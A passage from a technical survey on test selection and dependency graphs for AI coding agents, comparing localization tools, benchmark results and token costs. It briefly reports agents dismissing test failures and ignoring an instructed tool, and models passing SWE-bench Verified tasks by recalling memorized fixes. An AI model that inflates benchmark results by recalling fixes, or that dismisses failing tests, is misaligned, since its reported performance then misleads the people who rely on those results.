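A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code. Its result may depend on the time, a network connection, random numbers or the order in which two operations finish. This breaks the assumption behind safe selection, that a test's result changes only when the code it runs changes. A recording of the code a flaky test runs can also be incomplete. If a test of the shop's discounts applied a special offer only in December, a recording from November would not include the code for the offer.

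Small rates of random failure add up. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, the chance that at least one fails in a full run is 63%. Selecting 200 of the tests lowers the chance to 18%, but an agent that runs those 200 ten times during a task has an 86% chance of seeing at least one random failure. The agent may then try to fix code that works, or learn to dismiss failures. Agents already often dismiss failures, as the FeatureArc experiment showed.

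Rerunning a failed test on the old code helps show whether the edit caused the failure, but one run is weak evidence. A test that fails at random a third of the time has a 22% chance of passing once on the old version and then failing once on the new one, which looks just like a regression. With three runs on each version, the chance that it passes every old run and fails every new one is about 1%. Random failures also distort test selection based on history, because a test that often fails by chance can look sensitive to many edits. Facebook's method accounts for random failures.

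### What no test checks

A safe selection catches at most the errors that the whole suite would catch, so it misses any error that no test checks for. Suppose `test_invoice_footer` used a cart with real prices but still checked only the thank-you line. A safe method would select the test because it runs `parse_amount`, but the test would pass even if the invoice wrongly charged $2000.

An agent could write the missing tests, but the usual way of accepting them can let faults through. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines a design in which a model sees a proposed change, writes a test that runs the changed lines, and revises the test until it passes on the new code. If the new code is faulty, any test that survives this process either misses the fault or passes only when the fault is present. After the one-line edit to `parse_amount`, a generated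 test of `cart_total` could pass by checking only that the total is positive, or by expecting 2000 for a $20 cart. The second test would fail as soon as somebody corrected the total. The process would discard a test that expected 20, even though its failure would reveal the fault.

### Selecting tests for an agent

Most of this work was for continuous integration, but an agent may run tests many times before it submits anything, so the savings repeat. The suite of Seaborn, another plotting library in Wang, Pradel and Liu's study, takes over nine minutes, and NameRTS reduced this to a little over two on average. Ten full runs would take about an hour and a half, while ten runs of the selected tests would take 23 minutes. NameRTS only reduced SymPy's time from 23 minutes to about 16, which is still a long wait in the middle of a task.

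Test results also have to fit in the agent's context window. A broad edit can make hundreds of tests fail for the same reason, and the error messages can crowd out the code the agent needs to read. An agent would benefit from seeing a few failures with different causes first. The methods above limit how many tests can produce output, but they do not attempt this.

The agent may also not know how to run the tests. It has to find the right command and install the right versions of outside libraries, and some tests need a database or a network connection. Methods based on recordings require at least one complete run, so somebody must already have solved this problem. Static selection can identify the relevant tests before anybody has run them, but the agent still has to run them to find out whether they pass.

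Few researchers have built these methods into agents. Jiang and colleagues found in their survey that systems for fixing issues mostly ask a language model which tests are relevant. Agentless, for example, records which tests pass before the edit, has the model pick those that seem related to the edited code, and rejects a patch that makes any of them fail. The model can pick an irrelevant test and cause the system to reject a good patch, or omit a relevant one and let a regression through. Jiang and colleagues found no system that used program analysis for this step, and considered the available Python tools unsafe. NameRTS appeared a few months later and largely addresses the safety concern, but Wang, Pradel and Liu tested it on developers' commits and not with agents.

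*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) studied agents that repair faults, including some whose harness prescribes the order of steps. Those agents ran existing tests in over 90% of tasks but often chose the wrong ones. The share of relevant tests was 45% for Agentless and 4% for MASAI. Agents solved more of the tasks in which they ran at least one relevant test. This doesn't prove that running the test helped, because an agent that has already found the right code will also find its tests more easily. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may choose better.

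Agents generally don't select tests by dependency, but TDAD is one exception. Alonso and colleagues designed its output for a language model that searches text, whereas earlier tools passed their selections to a program that runs tests. TDAD is also meant to prevent regressions, not to save machine time, so a somewhat longer list is acceptable if it includes the test that would have failed and the agent looks that test up and runs it.

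## Does a dependency graph help agents find the right code and fix it?

Test selection happens after an edit, but a dependency graph could help an agent earlier, when it is working out which code to change. Researchers call this step localization, and most experiments that give agents a graph measure it. These experiments use issues that developers have already fixed and count how often the agent names the files or functions the developers changed.

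Localization and impact analysis follow the same graph in opposite directions. Suppose the shop has shipped the one-line edit to `parse_amount`, and a customer complains that the invoice for a $20 order shows $2000. The complaint points to `render_invoice`, but the fault is two calls further down. The agent finds it by following the arrows from each function to the functions it calls, but it would have to follow them backwards, from each function to its callers, to find out what a repair might break. An agent can therefore do well on localization and still overlook the callers that its fix will break.

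### A graph with its own tools

*LocAgent* (Chen, Tang et al., 2025) describes an agent that explores a graph of directories, files, classes and functions. The edges record which items contain, import, call or inherit from others. The model has three tools: one finds items by name or keyword, one lists everything within a chosen number of steps of an item, and one prints an item's code. For the invoice complaint, the agent could search for "invoice", list everything within two calls of `render_invoice`, and then read `parse_amount`.

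The LocAgent paper reports results on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LocAgent's first five answers included every function that the developers had changed in 73.4% of tasks. OpenHands, an open-source agent that uses ordinary commands such as grep, did so in 68.3% with the same model.

Much of LocAgent's accuracy came from its keyword search. In a version that ran on a small fine-tuned model, the first ten answers included all the changed functions in 71.5% of tasks. Removing the graph tool lowered this to 66.1%, and removing the keyword tool lowered it to 53.3%. Limiting the graph tool to one step lowered it to 66.8%, almost as much as removing the tool, so most of the tool's benefit came from reaching distant code in a single action.

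LocAgent did worse than Codex, which searches with grep, in two later comparisons. Lin and colleagues repeated the Lite test. *LARGER* used LocBench, a set of 560 issues that LocAgent's developers had assembled, and MuLocBench, which has 1,100 issues that involve several files. Both agents ran the same model within each comparison.

| Benchmark | What the first five answers had to include | LocAgent | Codex |
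|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | every changed function | 59.5% | 83.2% |
| LocBench | every changed file | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| MuLocBench | every changed file | 25.7% | 50.0% |

The size of these gaps is uncertain. LocAgent did worse here than in its developers' tests, where it scored 73.4% on Lite and 83.4% on LocBench with a much older model. The later set-ups may have suited it badly, and both teams were presenting their own alternatives. Still, the grep-based agent led on all three benchmarks, and better models probably explain much of its lead. An agent can follow dependencies without a graph by opening `invoice.py`, seeing that it imports `cart_total`, and then opening `cart.py`.

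An agent may also neglect a separate graph tool out of habit. In a pilot on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues offered the agent an optional call-graph tool, but it mostly kept using grep. *LARGER* attributes this to the way separate graph commands interrupt the agent's search. Other researchers tell the agent to use the graph first, as in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026).

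### Graph facts inside ordinary search results

CodeAnchor, Lin and colleagues' comment-writing tool, avoids the problem because the agent reads the graph along with the code. The standard comments list each function's callers and the functions it calls. Lin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.1-codex on files with and without the comments, without mentioning the comments in the prompt. They also turned off editing and testing, so the agent could only search and read. The token counts below refer to the word pieces that a model reads.

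| | Lite, plain files | Lite, with comments | Verified, plain files | Verified, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every changed function in the first five answers | 83.2% | 85.4% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| Tool calls per task | 35.3 | 33.7 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| Input tokens per task | 406,000 | 446,000 | 567,000 | 618,000 |

The gains of 2.2 and 1.2 points are small. If the comments had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one on Lite would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.041). The comments also made the agent less likely to name the right file first on Lite (89.8% of tasks instead of 91.2%), because it sometimes visited a neighbouring helper before the real target.

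In one Django task, an error raised while matching a web address crashed the page that should have reported it. Without the comments, the agent searched for "resolve", got 83 matches and ended up in unrelated code. With them, it saw a comment beside `technical_404_response` saying that `response_for_exception` uses that function, and went straight to the code that handles the crash. However, it used about twice as many input tokens with the comments (443,000) as without them (222,000).

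The comments also made the agent more consistent. Lin and colleagues ran 50 Lite tasks ten times each, and the standard deviation of the score between runs fell from 4.3 points to 2.2, which matters to anyone who runs an agent only once. However, their sample gave priority to tasks on which the two versions had disagreed, and ordinary tasks probably vary less to begin with. On Verified, the variation within individual tasks fell by less than a tenth, which could be chance.

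Adding configuration and data-flow links to the comments left the Lite score unchanged and used 30% more input tokens than the plain files, though the agent solved a few tasks it had otherwise failed, in which a value passes through several functions. Listing only callers made the agent slower and less accurate on Lite but worked as well as the full version on Verified. Verified has more functions with many links, and grep also searches comments, so in the full version a search for a popular helper also matches the comment beside every function that calls it. An agent needs only the list of callers to avoid breaking them, so the callers-only version may suit large projects, although it saved no tokens on Verified (620,000 per task, against 618,000 for the full version).

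To test whether better localization leads to better repairs, Lin and colleagues took the 80 Verified tasks on which the two versions had named different functions and gave each version's list to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 48 tasks with the list from the commented files, including all 38 that it fixed with the other list. Ten extra repairs would raise the score on the full 500 tasks by about two percentage points, assuming the other 420 tasks came out the same either way. The comments affected only which functions the repair agent received, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading a list of callers during the repair would stop an agent from breaking them.

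*LARGER* puts the graph into the search output instead of the files. For each match, the tool finds the function containing it in the graph, follows the links outward, drops low-confidence ones, and prints up to ten neighbours beside the match. A search for "parse_amount" in the shop could also show `render_invoice`, which plain grep misses.

With GPT-5.2, the graph-based tool in *LARGER* raised the share of tasks where the first five answers included every changed file from 74.1% to 87.0% on LocBench and from 50.0% to 55.7% on MuLocBench. Without the graph neighbours, the MuLocBench score fell to 48.2%, so the gain there came from the graph. The tool did not improve the first answer on MuLocBench (27.4%, against 28.0% for Codex). On a test-writing benchmark of 90 tasks, it beat Codex by about five tasks. *LARGER* doesn't test whether agents fix more issues.

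The gains of 2 and 13 points differ partly because the benchmarks leave different amounts of room for improvement. On Lite, plain Codex already had the right file among its first five answers 96.7% of the time, so a tool that finds files could add almost nothing. On LocBench, plain Codex missed the right file on a quarter of the tasks.

### An index switched on and off

A stronger test lets the agent complete the whole task. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Code Isn't Memory* with SuperCoder, a coding agent made by their employer, SuperAGI. Its index combines a call graph, a text index and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a program find code by meaning as well as by exact words. The agent uses the index through two tools, one for searching and one for listing a function's callers and callees.

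The researchers ran SuperCoder with and without the two tools on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python. They also ran OpenCode, an open-source agent that relies on text search. All three set-ups used Claude Opus 4.7 and attempted every task three times.

| | SuperCoder, index on | SuperCoder, index off | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a changed file among the first five files reached | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
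| Average share of the changed files among those five | 61.1% | 33.0% | 60.1% |
| Resolve rate | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Model calls per task | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

A file that appeared only in the index's results did not count until the agent searched for it, opened it or edited it, which keeps the comparison fair. The gain in resolve rate from switching the index on is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Bhola and colleagues ran ten such tests without correcting for the number of tests, but this result would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction.

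SuperCoder without its index is a weak baseline, though. It ran the same model as OpenCode and, much like OpenCode, had grep and could read any file, but it reached a changed file early in 44.3% of runs, compared with OpenCode's 75.3%. Something else in the harness, perhaps instructions written with the index in mind, made it poor at searching without the index. Most of the 40-point gain in localization therefore brought SuperCoder up to the level of an ordinary agent with grep.

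The comparison with OpenCode is more relevant to someone whose agent already searches well, but the advantage in resolve rate there could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The two harnesses also differ in much more than an index, so the comparison can't isolate the index's effect.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the dependency graph. Bhola and colleagues never ran the call graph without search by text and meaning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the call graph.

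### Changes that span several files

A graph should help most when a fix involves several files, because an issue often names only one of them, and calls or imports may connect that file to the rest. Bhola and colleagues found a larger gap in localization on tasks where developers had changed three or more files than on tasks with fewer. On the larger tasks, localization was 91.3% with the index and 44.9% without it.

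The index raised the resolve rate most on tasks with one changed file, by 11.4 points, compared with 4.6 points on tasks with two and 5.8 points on tasks with three or more. The last group contains only 27 tasks, so 5.8 points is about a task and a half. Bhola and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and claim no statistical significance for it. Dividing a small experiment in enough ways will make the effect look large in some group, so the pattern needs a test on new tasks.

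Their localization measure also doesn't answer this question well, because it counts a run as a success if the agent reaches any one of the changed files. The share of changed files reached is more informative, and it was almost equal for SuperCoder with its index (61.1%) and OpenCode (60.1%). The index helped the agent reach its first relevant file sooner but hardly helped it find all of them.

*LARGER* doesn't support this either. Its gain over Codex was smaller on MuLocBench, where issues involve several files, than on LocBench, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. Agents working on the SWE-Bench ProMax refactorings often stopped before updating distant call sites, so they do need help with wide changes, but the evidence that a graph provides that help is still weak.

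### Larger models need the map less

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tested the parts of such an index separately on models of different sizes. Nine open models, with roughly one to 33 billion parameters, searched for the code to change in 500 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set. Each model ran with grep and file reading alone, with search by meaning added, with graph tools added, and with both added. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before the main experiment and repeated every run five times.

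A run counted as correct if the first ten answers covered every changed function. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Grep only | Gain from meaning search | Gain from graph tools | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.3% | +6.9 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4% | +10.4 | +7.8 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.2% | +3.7 | +2.8 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9% | +3.2 | +1.8 | +2.6 |

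Meaning search did at least as well as the graph tools for every model, and for most sizes, adding the graph to it gave no measurable improvement. That makes it harder to credit the call graph for SuperCoder's results.

Bellam also tested placebo tools that looked identical to the real ones but returned random code from the same repository. They helped none of the models and made two small ones worse. The gains therefore came from the information the real tools returned, not from having more tools to try.

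In another experiment, Bellam began each task with a search result that contained the right functions mixed with random ones. Given this hint, the 1.7B model answered correctly about one-fifth as often as the 32B model, and the 4B model about three-fifths as often. The 32B model could use the hint but seldom needed it, because it came across the right code in most runs with grep alone.

The models in today's coding agents are much stronger than any of these nine, and if the trend continues, a graph will add little to their ability to find code. But the 32B model failed on more than two-thirds of the tasks even with every tool, and often it had seen the right function but did not choose it.

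### The right place and the wrong patch

*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map of the repository helps an agent fix code as well as find it. It gave Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at a low effort setting, one of five maps and an instruction to use it. The maps showed the definitions in each file, the call graph, the imports between files, the documentation, or all of these combined. The table shows the results for locating 152 bugs in the Linux kernel, resolving 253 issues from SWE-Bench Pro and fixing 166 security flaws.

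| Map | Faulty kernel file in the first ten answers | SWE-Bench Pro issues resolved | Security flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 49.0% | 28.9% |
| Definitions | 75.7% | 50.6% | 25.3% |
| Call graph | 77.0% | 46.2% | 34.3% |
| Imports | 75.7% | 49.4% | 31.9% |
| Documentation | 77.0% | 44.3% | 31.3% |
| Combined | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% |

The combined map clearly helped with the kernel. With it, the agent found 17 faulty files that the agent without a map had missed, and it missed none that the other had found. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent with the call graph solved 20 issues that the plain agent had failed and failed 27 that the plain agent had solved, a difference that could easily be chance. In 22 of those 27 failures, it edited the right files but wrote a faulty fix. The call graph did best on security flaws, where it gained 18 fixes and lost nine, but chance alone would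 produce a split that uneven about one time in eight.

Two kernel bugs show when a call graph helps with the search. In one, the system froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was two layers below the file system, in the code that sends requests to the remote machine. The agent with the call graph followed the chain of calls to that code, while the agent without the graph took 42 actions and still did not find the file.

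In the other, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. The card's driver loads its firmware without a direct call, so the graph had no arrow for it, and the agent ended up in the wrong part of the kernel. The plain agent's keyword search had ranked the right file first. In the shop, `run_export` could mislead an agent in the same way.

The other experiments also gained less in repairs than in localization, with one small exception:

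| Comparison | Change in localization | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues: LocAgent's answers in place of Agentless's own, same repair step | +15.0 points (functions) | +1.6 points |
| Lin and colleagues: comments added, on Verified | +1.2 points (functions) | about +2 points (projected) |
| Bhola and colleagues: index on instead of off | +40.2 points (files) | +8.5 points |
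| Bhola and colleagues: index on, compared with OpenCode | +9.2 points (files) | +5.1 points (may be chance) |

The localization figures measure different things, so only the contrast within each row is meaningful. Besides faulty patches, a likely reason for the contrast is that localization tests check only a short list of first answers, while a working agent keeps searching. Without its index, SuperCoder reached the right file late or not at all in more than half of its runs, yet it solved 41.9% of the tasks.

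The correct answer in these tests is also only the place one developer chose to edit. In the shop, converting cents back to dollars in either `cart_total` or `render_invoice` would give correct invoices, but a benchmark built from the owners' fix would count only the function they edited as correct.

### How far can SWE-bench Verified be trusted?

Several of these results rest on SWE-bench Verified or related sets of tasks from the same twelve projects. OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tests and memorized fixes, and both problems also affect comparisons of dependency tools.

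The flawed tests limit what any tool can achieve. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that required details the issue never mentioned. In a task from Pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. A dependency graph cannot supply that name, because the function does not exist until someone writes the fix. Another 18.8% had tests that checked behaviour the issue did not describe. One SymPy task describes a single problem, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

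The audit found about 82 tasks with faulty tests or descriptions, which OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible even for the best models and for people. By September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top system on Verified scored 97.0%, which leaves 15 failures. Even if all 15 were flawed tasks, it passed about 67 other flawed ones. A stronger model might guess some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but memorization probably accounts for many of these passes.

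GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter, `edit_only`, that it remembered from the release notes of a later version of Django. The tests required that parameter, but the issue did not ask for it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from an Astropy fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix from little more than the task's identifier.

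For a comparison of dependency tools, it matters more whether a model remembers how a project is laid out. A model that knows where Django keeps its field classes already has some of the information a dependency tool would provide. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by renaming each project's own files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the fault. A translation layer changed the new names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, and the bug stayed the same.

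| Model | Solved, original projects | Solved, disguised projects | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |

New names alone caused most of the drop in two of the three models and all of it in DeepSeek, while rewording the issue had little effect. In the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. On one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

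Strange names might make code harder to work with even if a model doesn't remember the original. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, and took only 8% more actions with it. This supports memory as the explanation, but 17.3% is 19 tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect from the names.

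A model can name the right file unaided without having memorized it, because issues often mention the code at fault. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study by Liang and colleagues found that models correctly named file paths from the benchmark up to 76% of the time, and paths from outside it, which they were less likely to have memorized, up to 53% of the time. Bellam found that, without access to the code, the 32B model named all the changed functions for 20.7% of 300 issues written after its release, against 32.8% with grep.

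When an issue names the function, an agent hardly needs a graph to find it. In Xu's six tasks from the requests library, where the issues mostly named the relevant code, grep and a language server both led to the right file every time.

Memorization cannot be the whole reason that graphs help so little with repairs. SWE-Bench Pro seems less affected by it, since OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Yet in Sepidband and colleagues' experiment, the call graph did not raise the resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro. That benchmark also has faulty tests, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a version whose tasks engineers have reviewed and repaired.

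A company's private code is more like the disguised projects than the originals, because the model has never seen its names or layout. A graph may therefore save an agent more searching in private code than the gains of one or two points on SWE-bench suggest. The evidence for this is indirect, because every comparison of graph tools above used public code, and Chen, Yang and colleagues gave their agents no graph.

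## Do agents use dependency tools when they have them, and at what cost?

A dependency graph saves searching only if the agent reads it. Lin and colleagues' agent mostly ignored an optional call-graph tool, but it saw comments in the source files whenever it opened them. How the harness delivers the information therefore matters as much as whether the graph is correct, and it also determines much of the cost.

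### Five ways to deliver the same fact

Suppose the harness has a call graph that connects `parse_amount` to `render_invoice`, and the agent is about to change `parse_amount`. The harness could pass that link to the agent in at least five ways.

| Delivery | What the agent has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the agent may call | Decide to ask, then choose the right query and the right function | The agent never asks |
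| Comments in the source files | Open the file, which it does anyway | Every reading costs more, even when the callers don't matter |
| A text file to search | Remember the file and look up the code it has edited | The agent submits without looking |
| A picture of the graph | Ask for it, then read names and arrows from an image | The picture contains no code |
| A check that the harness runs after each edit | Respond to the message | The message comes after the edit, and only if the check finds an error |

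The automatic check requires the least from the agent, but it works better for edits that cause visible errors than for edits that break code silently. After a silent edit, such as the change to cents, the agent still has to find `render_invoice` in one of the other ways.

### A tool that most trials ignored

In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a graph tool called CodeCompass. The test project was a blogging service of about 3,500 lines of Python in 40 files. Paipuru wrote 30 change requests and listed the files that a complete change would have to involve. For ten requests, a keyword search using the request's own words would find all the files. For another ten, the files were two to four imports away from one that the request named. For the last ten, the files were "hidden" dependencies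 that shared no words with the request.

One hidden task is to add a logger parameter to `BaseRepository`, a class in the project's database code. A complete change also involves `database.py`, which creates the repository objects. Given a file, CodeCompass returns every file connected to it by an import, inheritance or object creation, in either direction. The prompt told the agent to call CodeCompass before editing and to read every file it returned. In a third set-up, the prompt began with ten files ranked by how well their words matched the request.

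Each task ran three times in each set-up. Twelve of the 270 trials failed when the money for model calls ran out, which left 258. The score is coverage, the share of the required files that the agent read or edited.

| Tasks | Plain Claude Code | With ranked files | With CodeCompass | Trials that called CodeCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 90.0% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 6 of 27 |
| Import chain | 79.7% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 0 of 30 |
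| Hidden | 76.2% | 78.2% | 99.4% | 31 of 31 |

The gain of 23 points in coverage of hidden dependencies is large, but it doesn't show that the agent's changes were correct. Paipuru ran no tests on them, and a file counts as covered even if the agent reads it and then edits it wrongly or wrongly leaves it alone. The set-up also made high coverage likely, because the files that the plain agent missed were only one or two links from the file named in the request, and the prompt told the agent to read whatever the tool returned.

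Grep could have found the hidden files. CodeCompass lists `database.py` as importing the file that defines `BaseRepository`, and a Python import has to name its module, so a search for that module would have found `database.py`. The plain agent looked through the folder of repository classes but never ran that search.

Despite the instruction, the agent did not call CodeCompass in 51 of the 88 trials that offered it (58.0%). Paipuru reports average coverage of 99.5% in the trials that used the tool and 80.2% in those that did not, but this is not a controlled comparison because the two groups contain different tasks. The 37 trials that used the tool were 31 hidden-dependency trials and six keyword trials, while the other 51 were the 30 import-chain trials and 21 keyword trials. Even among the keyword trials, the agent decided when to call the tool, so the trials with a call may have differed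 in other ways too.

The prompt also affected tool use. With the first version, the agent called the tool in 30 of 35 hidden-dependency trials, and coverage was 96.6%. Paipuru then put the instruction in a checklist at the end of the prompt, and the agent used the tool in all 31 new trials. Paipuru describes the checklist only for the hidden-dependency tasks, so it may explain part of the contrast with the import-chain tasks. It can't explain all of it, because even before this change the agent used the tool in 30 of 35 hidden-dependency trials, compared with none of the 30 import-chain trials. Paipuru suggests that the agent calls the tool only when it senses difficulty. If so, it failed to recognize the difficulty of the import-chain tasks, where it missed about a quarter of the required files.

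### Agents look up callers when the task asks for callers

Xu gave three Claude models both grep and a language server and let them choose. The models used the language server for 0% to 6% of their searches when the task was to find the file that an issue required changing, and for 45% to 57% when it was to list every place that calls a given function. They evidently recognise when a task asks about callers. In the shop example, the owners ask only for cents, so the agent has to think of checking the callers itself.

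Giving Claude Opus 4.8 both grep and the language server did not improve its lists. It scored the same as with grep alone (an F-score of 0.706) and lower than with only the language server (0.778). Telling the agent to use the server first had little effect on its behaviour. On the tasks that named a bug to locate, it made four server queries and 51 grep searches, and its success rate fell from 100% to 89%.

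The language server did not reliably save tokens either. When locating code, Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with only the server than with only grep, and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. The smaller Haiku 4.5, which struggled with grep's irrelevant matches, used 26% fewer. These differences are rough estimates because there were only six tasks. One reason for the extra tokens is that the server Xu used returned only file names and line numbers, so the agent had to open the files to see the code, whereas grep prints each matching line.

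Xu tested the effect of that format on six renames that each touched several files. The agent with grep completed all of them. With bare locations from the language server it completed 67%, and with a few lines of code beside each location 83%, while the average number of files it read per task fell from 15.2 to 3.2. One rename failed in both server versions because the old name remained in a comment, which a language server doesn't count as a use. Xu's scoring favoured grep here because it treated any leftover name as a failure, even though a stale comment doesn't break the program.

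A server helps most when a name is common. In Hono, a web framework written in TypeScript, grep had a precision of 0.07 for callers of `parseAccept`, and the server raised the F-score by 0.55. For `decodeBase64`, whose matches were all real calls, the server added nothing. In the shop, grep would do well enough on `parse_amount`, but an agent looking for calls to a voucher's `apply` method could benefit from the server.

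### What a graph costs over a whole task

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* measured the cost of whole tasks with and without CodeGraph, a popular open-source tool. CodeGraph indexes a repository and refreshes the index as the agent edits. The agent can query it for a function's code, location, callers or callees, or for the code that a change may affect. The prompt made CodeGraph the primary way to find and read functions, but left grep available.

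The study used two harnesses, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, which is small, open-source and works through shell commands. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its main model and handed some exploration to the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Mini-SWE-Agent ran with three different models. The researchers used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, though CodeGraph failed to run on 13 of the Pro tasks. They ran every set-up without CodeGraph three times to see how much costs vary by chance, and called a change robust if it clearly exceeded that variation.

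| Harness and model | Change in cost, Verified | Change in cost, Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | +8.30% | +12.19% (robust) |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −3.03% | −0.25% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | +28.14% (robust) | +8.39% (robust) |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | −3.29% | +12.99% (robust) |

None of the eight settings showed a robust saving, and four showed a robust increase. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, except that Qwen-3.5 Plus, the weakest of the four set-ups, solved 5.3 percentage points more of the Verified tasks with CodeGraph. That fits Bellam's finding that weaker models gain more from such tools, although Qwen-3.5 Plus did slightly worse with CodeGraph on Pro.

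In Claude Code, the agent made about 30% fewer tool calls with CodeGraph, and it re-read code it had already seen 84% less often on Verified and 76% less often on Pro. But the total number of tokens barely changed, because such re-reading had originally accounted for only about 5% of the cost of a task, and each CodeGraph answer was 8 to 17 times as long as an ordinary search result.

The cost rose because a more expensive model processed those tokens. Without CodeGraph, Claude Code called Haiku about 5 times per task on Verified and 11 times on Pro. With CodeGraph, it never called Haiku, and the long answers went to Sonnet, which costs three times as much per token.

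Mini-SWE-Agent has no helper model, so its costs rose for a different reason. With MiniMax-M3 on both benchmarks and Qwen-3.5 Plus on Pro, the agent searched about as much as before and added roughly six CodeGraph queries per task. In the other three settings, CodeGraph queries replaced more than a fifth of the ordinary searches, but CodeGraph's longer answers offset the savings.

These agents called CodeGraph in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, whereas Paipuru's often ignored their tool. But they used it mainly to read code and find definitions, which any agent can do without a graph. Only 0.6% to 1.6% of Claude Code's queries asked for callers, callees or the impact of a change, which on Verified comes to about one such query in 80 tasks. With Mini-SWE-Agent the share was 3% to 7%. Because the agents almost never checked a function's callers before changing it, the study provides little evidence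 about what would happen if they did.

Seven general rules added to the prompt saved more money than the graph. They included reusing code already in the conversation and repeating a test only when there was a reason to. The rules robustly cut costs in six of the eight settings, by 7.88% to 41.73%, and lowered the pass rate in only one, by 1.5 points.

### How a graph can save tokens on a question and not on a task

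Vogel and colleagues report a tenfold saving for Codebase-Memory, which seems to contradict these results. They asked two agents 12 kinds of question about one project in each of 31 programming languages. Typical questions were which functions call a given function and which functions have the most connections. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, but one queried the graph while the other searched and read files.

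| | Graph agent | File-reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Tool calls per question | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Average quality of the answers | 83% | 92% |

When asked to rank callers or find the most connected functions, the graph agent did as well as the other agent or better on 19 of the 31 languages. It did worse when the answer depended on the code itself, because the graph stores relations, not lines of code. On a C project full of macros (shorthand that the compiler expands), its answers scored 58% for quality, against 100% for the other agent's. The first author graded all the answers, and no agent edited anything.

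Both results can be true because they measure different work. A question about callers has a short answer that a graph can supply in one step. Repairing a bug also requires reading code, writing a fix and running tests, which the graph does little to shorten. In the CodeGraph study, Claude Code used about 0.9 million tokens per Verified task, counting the conversation again each time the harness sent it to the model. Saving 9,000 tokens on one question reduces that by about 1%. The saving would be larger early in a task, since the model would otherwise re-read the long search results at every later step, but the agents asked such questions too rarely for the total saving to be large.

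Answers also differ in length. One CodeGraph answer in Claude Code averaged about 5,200 tokens, five times what Codebase-Memory's agent used on a whole question. When Claude Code requests a function's source from CodeGraph, it gets the code of every match, along with each match's callers and dependencies. A bare list of callers would use far fewer tokens, but the agent would then have to open the files it needed, as Xu's experiment showed. Returning a few lines of code around each call may be a good compromise.

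### Pictures of the graph

Some models accept images, and a diagram can show many dependencies in little space. In *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew the part of the dependency graph around a chosen file or function and gave the picture to Mini-SWE-Agent. They tested this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

When the commands for searching and reading files returned only diagrams instead of text, the share of tasks solved fell by 13.6 to 34.1 percentage points in the three models tested. Costs rose by 27% to 268% as the agents requested more diagrams, looking for details that the diagrams did not contain.

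Added to the ordinary text tools, the pictures did better:

| Model | Tasks solved, text only | Change with pictures | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | +0.4 points | −26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.0% | −2.2 points | −46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | +1.8 points | −3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51.0% | +1.0 points | −6% |

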